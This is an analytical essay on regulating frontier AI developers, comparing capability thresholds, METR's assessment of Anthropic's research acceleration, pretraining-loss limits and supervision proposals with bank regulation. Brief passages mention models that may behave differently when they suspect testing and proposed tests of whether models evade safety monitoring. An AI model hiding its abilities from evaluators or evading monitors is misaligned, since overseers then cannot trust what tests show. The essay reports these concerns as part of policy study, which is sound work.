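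Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do. It had 145 staff in July, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to Soares. By comparison, a single American agency once had more than 30 examiners inside one bank the size of Citibank. There are far fewer leading AI developers than banks, and the AI Office can consult a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But its staff have to check compute estimates, judge requests for exemption, look for dangerous models below the threshold and investigate incidents.

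According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Pour Demain, a think tank that also backed the open letter, has recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

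## Capability thresholds that AI companies set for themselves

California and the EU use training compute to identify the models that need the most attention, but both leave developers to work out most of the safeguards. Developers describe these safeguards in a safety framework, which contains capability thresholds, the levels of measured or expected ability at which they plan extra precautions. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had just examined the same question using Anthropic's internal data, so outsiders can compare the company's judgement with METR's.

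### From a dangerous capability to a safeguard

A developer starts by naming a capability that would be too dangerous without safeguards. One example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. The developer then chooses tests for that capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, with and without a model, to measure how much the model improves their chances of success.

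The developer's own staff judge whether the results put the model over the threshold. If so, the developer applies safeguards it also chose. For this threshold, Anthropic uses classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges), restricts who can use the model without them, pays people who find ways around the classifiers, and protects the model's weights against theft.

Judging the results is the hardest part. Suppose 10% of novices succeed without the model and 25% succeed with it. Somebody still has to decide whether an increase of 15 percentage points counts as significant help. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will settle such questions. Its policy instead calls for a "strong argument" that the risk is low, and Anthropic admits that companies may disagree about what a good argument looks like. This is principles-based regulation in which the firm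 both writes and interprets the principle. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

### Three thresholds for the same danger

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, partly because faster research could make every other dangerous capability arrive sooner. OpenAI defined its threshold in the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind did so in the September 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework.

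| Developer | Threshold based on the pace of progress | Threshold based on replacing researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Twice the earlier pace, observed or expected, with AI plausibly a substantial cause | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost |
| OpenAI (April 2025), upper level | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | An AI agent better at research than human scientists |
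| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Progress substantially faster than in the past because of AI | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

OpenAI also has a lower level, which a model reaches when it helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. OpenAI requires safeguards before release at the lower level, and during development as well at the upper level.

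A developer whose research had doubled in speed would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far below OpenAI's upper one. It would be unclear whether the developer had met Google DeepMind's, because that threshold uses the word "substantially" without giving a number. Banks with internal models, by contrast, at least put their estimates into the same regulatory formula.

### Commitments that developers can revise

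Changing the threshold that applied to SVB took an act of Congress, but an AI developer can change its own thresholds. Anthropic (2026) logs its revisions and gives reasons for many of them. In October 2024, after completing one set of tests three days late, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not rush them. In March 2025 it split its AI research threshold into two levels, one for automating entry-level research and one for a dramatic acceleration. Two months later it narrowed a security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

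The largest change came in February 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer commits to doing the latter on its own. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

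In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz criticised Anthropic for abandoning earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and its argument about competition is reasonable. But that argument applies most strongly when rivals are close behind, which is also when a developer is most tempted to cut corners, so a commitment that the developer abandons under those conditions offers the public little protection.

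Anthropic's competitors have made similar reservations. In 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but would announce the change and check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Google DeepMind also said that whether it adopted some measures might depend on what others did. Companies also change which dangers their frameworks cover. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, preferring to handle it through rules on how people use its products. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework five months later.

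Some of Anthropic's revisions have increased outside scrutiny. The company now publishes regular risk reports, and since April 2026 the trust that helps oversee it has had the power to approve its choice of external reviewers.

### What doubling the pace of research means

Anthropic's test for AI-accelerated research compares the current pace with two baselines: the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Progress must be twice as fast as both. The policy illustrates this with a year in which training compute and the efficiency of training methods each grow threefold:

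normal year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold progress

doubled pace: 9 × 9 = 81-fold progress

Doubling the pace means fitting two normal years of gains into one, and those gains multiply to 81-fold. If compute still grows only threefold, efficiency has to grow 27-fold (81 ÷ 3), which is three normal years of efficiency gains (3 × 3 × 3) in one year.

Individual researchers would have to speed up even more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that better methods depend equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If the supply of computing power doesn't speed up, researchers' work has to increase by the square of the desired gain, so improving methods two to three times as fast would take four to nine times as much work. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks the true figure may now be about ten, because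 researchers have already used the easier ideas. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance.

### Anthropic's verdict and METR's

Anthropic had trouble applying the threshold well before reaching it. In February 2026 it acknowledged that it was becoming harder to be confident that its models had not met an earlier version of the threshold, and that the decision required more subjective judgement than it would like. Its risk report that month relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse to provide much evidence, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the model the report covered posed very little risk, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

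The next report, in August, led to a more serious disagreement. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

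The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two and Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it left out the uncertainty most relevant to whether the company had reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July were already over this early-warning threshold, though METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

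METR's investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on training, computing power and test scores. The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

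Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times.

The causes are less certain than the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. In informal polls, some Anthropic staff put their own speed-up as high as twelvefold, close to Cotra's figure of ten. METR gave the polls little weight because staff had not thought hard about their answers. It also found that AI systems had yet to carry out major model-training tasks on their own.

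Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. This is a real concern, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help competitors do the same. But the redactions also leave the public relying on METR's word for much of the case.

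METR had agreed in advance that it could reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. These terms were better than those for an October review of another part of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Even in the larger investigation, Anthropic could refuse METR's requests for information, which banks normally cannot do when their supervisors ask questions.

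### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic first told potential investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic filed an amendment stating that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on expected models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before it filed the amendment, Anthropic had said in its technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the technical report's statement is about a single model, while the amendment's is about the direction of the company's research.

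Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but that conclusion depends heavily on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and warned that Anthropic's relatively slow progress in the past might have inflated its estimate. A developer that used to improve slowly can double its pace more easily than one that was already fast. Given this caveat and the lower figure of 1.4, the public evidence supports a large acceleration better than it supports a precise doubling.

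Basing an early warning on a forecast is sensible. The Federal Reserve's stricter rules began to apply to Silicon Valley Bank late, partly because they depended on past averages and long transition periods. But a forecast also gives the developer more discretion, because outsiders can't test it until the period it covers is over.

The threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plans include ambitious research on security, comprehensive logs of its AI development, searches for dangerous behaviour in its models, and a risk report that at least one independent expert reviews. It recommends much stronger protection for the whole industry, including security good enough to resist well-resourced attackers, but does not promise to provide this alone. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late November Anthropic did postpone the initial training of its next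 model by six weeks because of concerns about AI improving itself.

### Why capability is harder to measure than a balance sheet

Banks and their auditors can disagree about the value of a mortgage bond, but they measure it in the same unit, and an extra £1 billion is the same amount of money at a small bank as at a large one. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no comparable unit. On a capability index, a rise from 130 to 140 may be a larger or smaller improvement than a rise from 140 to 150. This makes it hard to tell whether a company has reached a threshold that requires progress to be twice as fast, because there is no agreed unit for measuring progress.

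The choice of dates can matter as much as the choice of scale. Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, showed progress on a single index speeding up by a factor of 1.86 if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.28 if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6.

Tests can also miss abilities that a model has. Anthropic's review of its first year of testing found that some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as using the best of several attempts, so a low score may reflect a weak test. Tests that computers can mark suit an index but reveal little about work without a clear right answer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

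Models may also behave differently if they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of tests more often than the company believes.

### Pretraining loss as a trigger

Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems because it comes from a simple calculation. Testers give a model text that it has not seen, and record the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next:

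loss = average of −ln(probability assigned to the actual next token)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of about 0.69. At 60%, the loss falls to about 0.51. Researchers often express the same result as "perplexity", which is e raised to the power of the loss.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed that developers not pass agreed limits on loss and other measurements until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models.

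Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's own data. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after its first stage of training, but a poor basis for a limit by itself. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Faisal. OpenAI's models showed an even wider gap:

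| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The higher score comes largely from reinforcement learning after the initial training, which raised scores with almost no change in loss. Kaplan concluded that a low loss shows a model has at least a certain level of ability, but a high loss does not rule out greater ability.

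Kaplan warned that developers might respond to a limit on loss by training smaller initial models and relying more heavily on reinforcement learning, which could be less safe. Banks responded similarly to the fixed risk weights of Basel I by choosing the riskier borrowers in each category.

A developer could also manipulate the measured loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. If it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, its loss is infinite and it appears incapable. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but they would need to read the training code and data to catch subtler ones. Even then, they might struggle to say what counts as cheating, because a developer could have ordinary technical reasons to change how it divides text into tokens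 or to train a model to predict several tokens at once.

Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a limit on loss if a reasonable outside body oversees it. They consider it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument, and think developers could improve it as weaknesses appeared. Pachocki had acknowledged that loss misses progress made after initial training, and had never proposed relying on it alone. Kaplan's figures are therefore a strong argument against relying only on loss, but a weaker one against using it alongside other measures. He proposes combining a capability score, tests of whether models can evade safety monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is accelerating research.

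### How far the comparison with banks' models holds

Banks' internal models are a close precedent for these thresholds because banks and AI developers can both choose among defensible methods when the result affects their duties. In August, Anthropic's public statement gave the reassuring side of a borderline estimate. Researchers on Basel II suspected that choices of this sort lay behind banks' low estimates of default. But they had data on many banks and thousands of loans, while the disagreement over the August report is a single case.

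Anthropic's incentives were also more mixed than a bank's. A bank that estimates its risk as low can hold less capital. For Anthropic, meeting the threshold brings more scrutiny, but fast progress may attract investors, and a company that conceals a risk in its prospectus may face lawsuits. Anthropic also gave METR the private report that made its public wording look selective. Its judgment may still have been biased, but these facts make the direction of any bias harder to predict.

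The comparison fails mainly because banks eventually find out whether their risk estimates were right. Defaults exposed the German banks' low estimates within a few years, and trading losses can expose a bad value-at-risk model much sooner. If nobody uses an AI model to make a biological weapon, the safeguards may have worked, the model may have been too weak to help, or nobody may have tried. Developers also can't rely on catastrophes to find the right threshold, because even one would be unacceptable.

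The threshold for AI-accelerated research is easier to check, because the scores of later models can show whether progress sped up as Anthropic expects. But the company could train several more generations of models before the scores were conclusive, and METR's experience suggests that people would still disagree about the baseline and how much of the acceleration came from AI.

Bank regulators also had tools that nobody yet has for capability thresholds. Supervisors had to approve a bank's risk model before the bank could use it to calculate its capital requirement, and the output floor now limits how far the model can lower that requirement. Plosser and Santos could compare different banks' estimates for the same borrower. Independent testers can run the same tests on every company's released AI models, but they need the developers' permission to examine the more capable models kept for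 internal research.

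## Plans to supervise AI companies like banks, and the charge of regulatory capture

Several proposals would give AI regulators powers closer to a bank supervisor's, so that outside scrutiny would no longer require a developer's permission. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published one such proposal in November 2026, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it regulatory capture.

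### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues recommend that lawmakers start with broad duties, such as keeping the risks from frontier AI at an acceptable level, and that regulators closely monitor how developers meet them. Before releasing a model, a developer might have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. The regulator could investigate and order changes, and might keep staff permanently in developers' offices. Independent testers would look for dangerous capabilities and check whether companies follow their own policies.

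Under this plan, lawmakers would at first write detailed rules only where they already know what to ask for, such as the categories of information that developers must report about a model. More duties would become rules as good practice settled and regulators gained expertise. American nuclear regulators, who had more expertise of their own, instead began with concrete rules and later moved towards principles.

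The recommendation depends on seven assumptions that Schuett and colleagues made in 2024. They accept that a regime with more rules might be better if some of these assumptions are wrong.

| Assumption | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change quickly | California's definition of an incident missed the Hugging Face intrusion | Yes |
| Many safety practices are still new | Anthropic can't yet say which tests would settle whether a model has reached a threshold | Yes |
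| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | They have the models and the data, but outsiders designed the index on which Anthropic measures its progress | Mostly |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause alone, citing competition | Yes |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | The EU's AI Office had 38 people working on AI safety, and California mainly receives documents | Yes |
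| Regulators can judge companies' methods better than they can write detailed rules | METR spent 11 weeks on one threshold and still thought the answer could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 | Doubtful |
| Developers can cope with unclear duties | The leading companies can, but many more may soon pass the EU's compute threshold | For now |

The doubtful assumption matters most, because a principle works only as well as officials can judge whether a company has met it. Schuett and colleagues argue that assessing a safety practice is much easier than specifying one, and that regulators can ask independent experts for help. But METR's staff are such experts, and they could not settle the question. In finance, supervisors approved risk models that turned out to underestimate defaults. Officials need less expertise to check compliance with a rule that sets a date or a number than with a principle.

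Developers' incentives do not clearly favour principles over rules either. Schuett and colleagues admit that a company with the wrong incentives may choose poor safeguards under a principle or game a rule. The evidence supports their plan for safety testing, where nobody yet knows the right method, but it supports firmer rules for incident reporting and inspectors' access, where officials can already specify what they want.

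Their third recommendation, to build up regulators' capacity urgently, is the easiest to neglect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed American framework under which CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate each frontier model before its release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead anyway, so developers would gain from an understaffed regulator.

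### Regulating the company instead of the model

The Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies, whatever models they train. Its sample legal text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

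Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with American financial regulation, in which many duties depend on the size of the institution. Drug regulators approve one product at a time. A pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's controls can suddenly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because attackers keep finding new ways to make a widely used model misbehave and the developer has to keep watching for new attacks.

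Their argument against compute thresholds starts with OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. It outperformed other leading models largely because OpenAI had trained it to reason before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding, and its training compute was almost certainly below the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's vetoed SB 1047.

Legislators would also have to decide what counts as training compute. They would need to say whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, and whether compute used by one model to discover a better design for the next counts towards the second model's total. States could decide these questions differently, so a model covered by one state's law could fall outside a similar law in another.

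A threshold based directly on dangerous capabilities could be worse. If discovering a capability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for it.

Some risks also don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. A law that covered only individual models above a threshold could miss all of these.

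The spending test would cover well-funded start-ups with few sales, which California's revenue test misses. Because it counts planned spending, it would also catch a fast-growing company sooner than a test based on past averages, like the one that delayed stricter rules for Silicon Valley Bank.

But a billion dollars buys a lot of training. At the rough cost of $140 million for 10^26 operations, it would pay for about seven such runs:

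$1 billion ÷ $140 million ≈ 7.1

A lean developer could therefore train a model several times above California's threshold without being covered by the law. Better training methods would widen that gap every year. A company might also spread its research over several subsidiaries or label some of it as ordinary product work. Legislators could address the use of subsidiaries by counting the whole group as one company, as the Dodd-Frank Act did for banks, but an auditor would have to check the labels.

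Ball and Ramakrishnan want legislators to choose the spending threshold, and they deliberately leave the companies' duties open. Their design therefore settles which companies a regulator supervises, but not who pays for the supervision or what the regulator gets to see. It lets the regulator ask about the whole business, including security, staff vetting and models the company never sells.

### An industry body under a public regulator

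In the United States, almost every firm that trades securities for the public must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that writes rules for its members, examines them and can fine or expel them. Members fund FINRA through fees. The SEC oversees it, approves most of its rules and can overturn its penalties.

An AI body on this model could pay salaries closer to those at the companies, which would ease the shortage of expertise. It would decide most questions itself, and the public regulator would depend on the information the body passed on unless the law also gave officials direct access.

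AI companies have so far tried only voluntary oversight, signing an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026 to police themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found in December that no new laws or real enforcement had followed. FINRA has power over brokers because they must belong to it to deal with the public. But an AI company can leave an accord, just as investment banks could leave the SEC's voluntary programme.

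The small number of leading AI companies is another problem. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, so it could lose one without serious harm. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If they funded a regulator equally, each would provide about 20% of its income, more than the 12% to 15% that Washington Mutual provided to the Office of Thrift Supervision. A compulsory levy would reduce the danger of capture, because a company could not take its fees to a more lenient regulator. But a handful of close rivals would still be writing the rules that any newcomer had to meet.

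Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei had been moving towards stronger regulation all year. In June he wanted mandatory testing for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September he committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then outlined a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, summarises most of its provisions:

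- *Risk assessment.* Developers would assess every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally. They would disclose serious incidents and share the sensitive details with regulators or independent evaluators.
- *Testing.* Government agencies, or private bodies they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a release or an internal training run.
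- *Evaluators inside companies.* Outsiders with access like an employee's would check that safety practices work as the company describes them.
- *A speed limit.* A developer would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build its successors.
- *Pacing.* A qualified agency would hold back models that reached a capability threshold without adequate safeguards.

In the Hugging Face case, the first two provisions of Amodei's plan would have required OpenAI to assess the two models before testing them internally, and probably to report the intrusion as a serious incident.

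The government would make the main decisions. Amodei wants a defined procedure for blocking a model, so that officials can't act arbitrarily or in secret. Parekh thinks the power over training runs comes close to a licence to train, because an agency could use it even without an imminent danger. He also notes that the call for limits OpenAI's leaders published the same day gave the government no role in enforcing them.

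Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, compares the evaluators to the examiners whom bank supervisors place inside banks, although outside evaluators, unlike bank examiners, may not work for the government. To address redactions like those Anthropic made to METR's findings, a law could require evaluators to give the regulator everything they find, even if the public sees less. Otherwise the regulator could come to rely on an evaluator's summary, as it now relies on the company's.

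It is less clear who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework published in June, proposed that each developer engage at least one independent evaluator, while governments and industry set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding and access. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the evaluator could have no financial ties to the developer, and that a system of ratings and assignments would stop companies from shopping for a lenient one.

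An evaluator that a developer hires and pays has a financial tie to that developer. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before 2008, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated the mortgage securities they sold. The Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study a system in which a neutral body would assign the agencies, but the SEC never introduced one. Legislators could have AI developers pay into a common fund and let the regulator choose the evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that the government might do the evaluations faster and more independently itself, since there are so few companies to assess.

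### How much would a waiting period slow things down?

Amodei suggested legally requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic adopted its own wait of only 14 days, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported. Amodei said the company might lengthen it, and that even a short delay stops a developer from immediately using a new model to build its successor.

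The effect depends on how much faster the new model makes research. Suppose it would speed up work by a factor of k. During the wait, researchers carry on at the old speed, so they lose only the extra progress that the new model would have given them:

delay to the next model = length of wait × (1 − 1/k)

If the new model doubles the pace of research, a 14-day wait delays the next model by 7 days and a 90-day wait delays it by 45. If it makes research ten times as fast, the delays are about 13 and 81 days. The rule therefore delays the next model most when the acceleration is greatest, which is useful, but a 14-day wait slows development only a little in either case.

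Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, tentatively suggest a much longer wait of about nine months. They also propose fixed shares of computing power, for example at least 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for safety work whose code and results the company publishes. Auditors with access inside the company would check the shares, but because of the publication requirement they would not have to decide which research really counts as safety research.

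These are rules, and auditors could measure compliance with them. Lifland and colleagues' ideal is closer to a principle. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would run a total risk of about 11% (1 − 0.99^12), so the accuracy of the assessors' estimates would matter a great deal. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are subjective and that this option would work worst under an incompetent or malicious government.

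A waiting period is simpler, though a company could still dispute whether it applies. The company might present a new model as an update to an old one, or say that an employee who used the new model to fix a program was not doing AI research. Evaluators would have to read internal logs to check such claims.

### Is the plan regulatory capture?

Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, said that Amodei's rules would create "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but start-ups could not. He added that the rules would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

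Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If complying with the law cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, it would take 4% of the revenue of a company that earned $500 million and 0.1% of the revenue of one that earned $20 billion. But Peltzman's milder view of capture applies here too, and unequal costs alone do not show that Anthropic designed the rules to hurt its rivals.

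Sacks's point about custom models is weaker. Amodei's plan applies to frontier models, and a business that adapts a small model for its own customer service does not train one. VandeHei and Allen reply that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that anybody can download and strip of their safeguards. If legislators regulated those models as well, Sacks's objection would be much stronger.

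Amodei (2026) had already noted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic is accused of regulatory capture when it supports regulation. His motives are impossible to check, but the terms of his proposal offer some evidence. A company that wanted protection would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to shield companies that comply from lawsuits. According to Parekh, Amodei instead wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm.

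The waiting period is also unlikely to keep out start-ups, because it doesn't affect companies without a frontier model. It could help Anthropic against its closest rivals, because slowing every developer makes the leader harder to overtake. Karpf's worry about a leading company that wants to slow the race is therefore more convincing than Sacks's worry about small businesses. The other weakness is the choice of evaluators, because a developer that picks its own evaluator can influence the result without changing the law.

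Sacks prefers product liability to official approval, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. The EU's strict product liability rules, due to start on 9 December 2026, take this approach. Courts are harder for one industry to capture than a specialised agency, and a small company pays nothing unless its product causes harm. But courts act after the damage. They can't collect more than a company owns, so the threat of a lawsuit has least effect on the largest risks. Liability could work alongside supervision, as Amodei proposes, but it is a poor substitute.

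### Influence that weakens rules and influence that burdens rivals

In AI policy, "capture" can mean that companies persuade legislators to drop or weaken a rule, which harms the public. It can also mean nearly the opposite, that large companies support a strict rule because it costs their smaller competitors more, which harms those competitors and eventually customers.

In 2024 Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would leave AI unregulated or weakly regulated, or make regulation favour some goals over others. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and 10 mentioned influence through academic research. Their informed opinions predate most of the current laws and can't show how much lobbying changed any law.

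Events since then offer better evidence of regulation being weakened, because California's legislators diluted SB 53 in response to opponents. The higher revenue threshold also spared mid-sized developers, whom a large company would want covered if it aimed to burden them. No American law yet requires a licence to train a model, so the harm Sacks describes remains a prediction.

A company's support for regulation is hard to interpret because the company can have several motives at once. When OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, it may have been applying what it learned from the Hugging Face intrusion, trying to repair its reputation, or trying to make sure its competitors had the same duties.

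People also move between the companies, the government and the organisations that write proposals. Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the Carnegie paper. Such moves bring in expertise that governments lack, and research on bank regulators gives little support to the idea that moving between jobs in this way generally makes officials lenient. But few people understand frontier models, so shared beliefs could spread easily among them.

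The companies don't always get their way in Washington. Curi (2026) reported in October, in *Washington's message to AI execs*, that AI's leaders were becoming a political liability there. Sacks told CBS News in September that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" and that safety was up to developers (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but the president would still have to sign any law. Even if Congress created the agency Amodei wants, its officials might lack the political support that Black thought regulators need to impose sanctions.

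### How far can AI regulators copy bank supervision?

Philipp Paech has called on governments to commit to digital regulation on the scale of the reforms after the financial crisis. American bank supervision is now moving in the other direction. *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency limited how many days examiners can spend at banks. Legislators who want AI companies supervised "like the banks" would therefore have to say which period of bank supervision they mean.

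These plans would also have to protect evaluators from capture when they spend years among the people they check. Sanneh (2026) reports in *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* that in June the Government Accountability Office repeated its concern that the FDIC does not require the case managers on its supervisory teams to rotate. The risk of capture would be at least as great at an AI company, where evaluators may share the staff's training and friends and might hope to work there later.

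However, rotating staff can weaken supervision, as changes of manager weakened the FSA's supervision of HBOS. An AI evaluator may need months to understand one company's systems, and with only about five companies to supervise, a regulator would have few places to move people. It could stagger the moves so that at least one person on each team always knew the company well, and have someone outside the team review its conclusions.

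The comparison between banks and AI companies is weakest when supervision fails. Washington Mutual's depositors kept their money when the bank failed, but nobody can take back a dangerous model once thieves have copied its weights or its developer has published them. An AI regulator therefore has a better reason than a bank regulator to intervene before a product exists, but that is when it would have the least evidence about the product.
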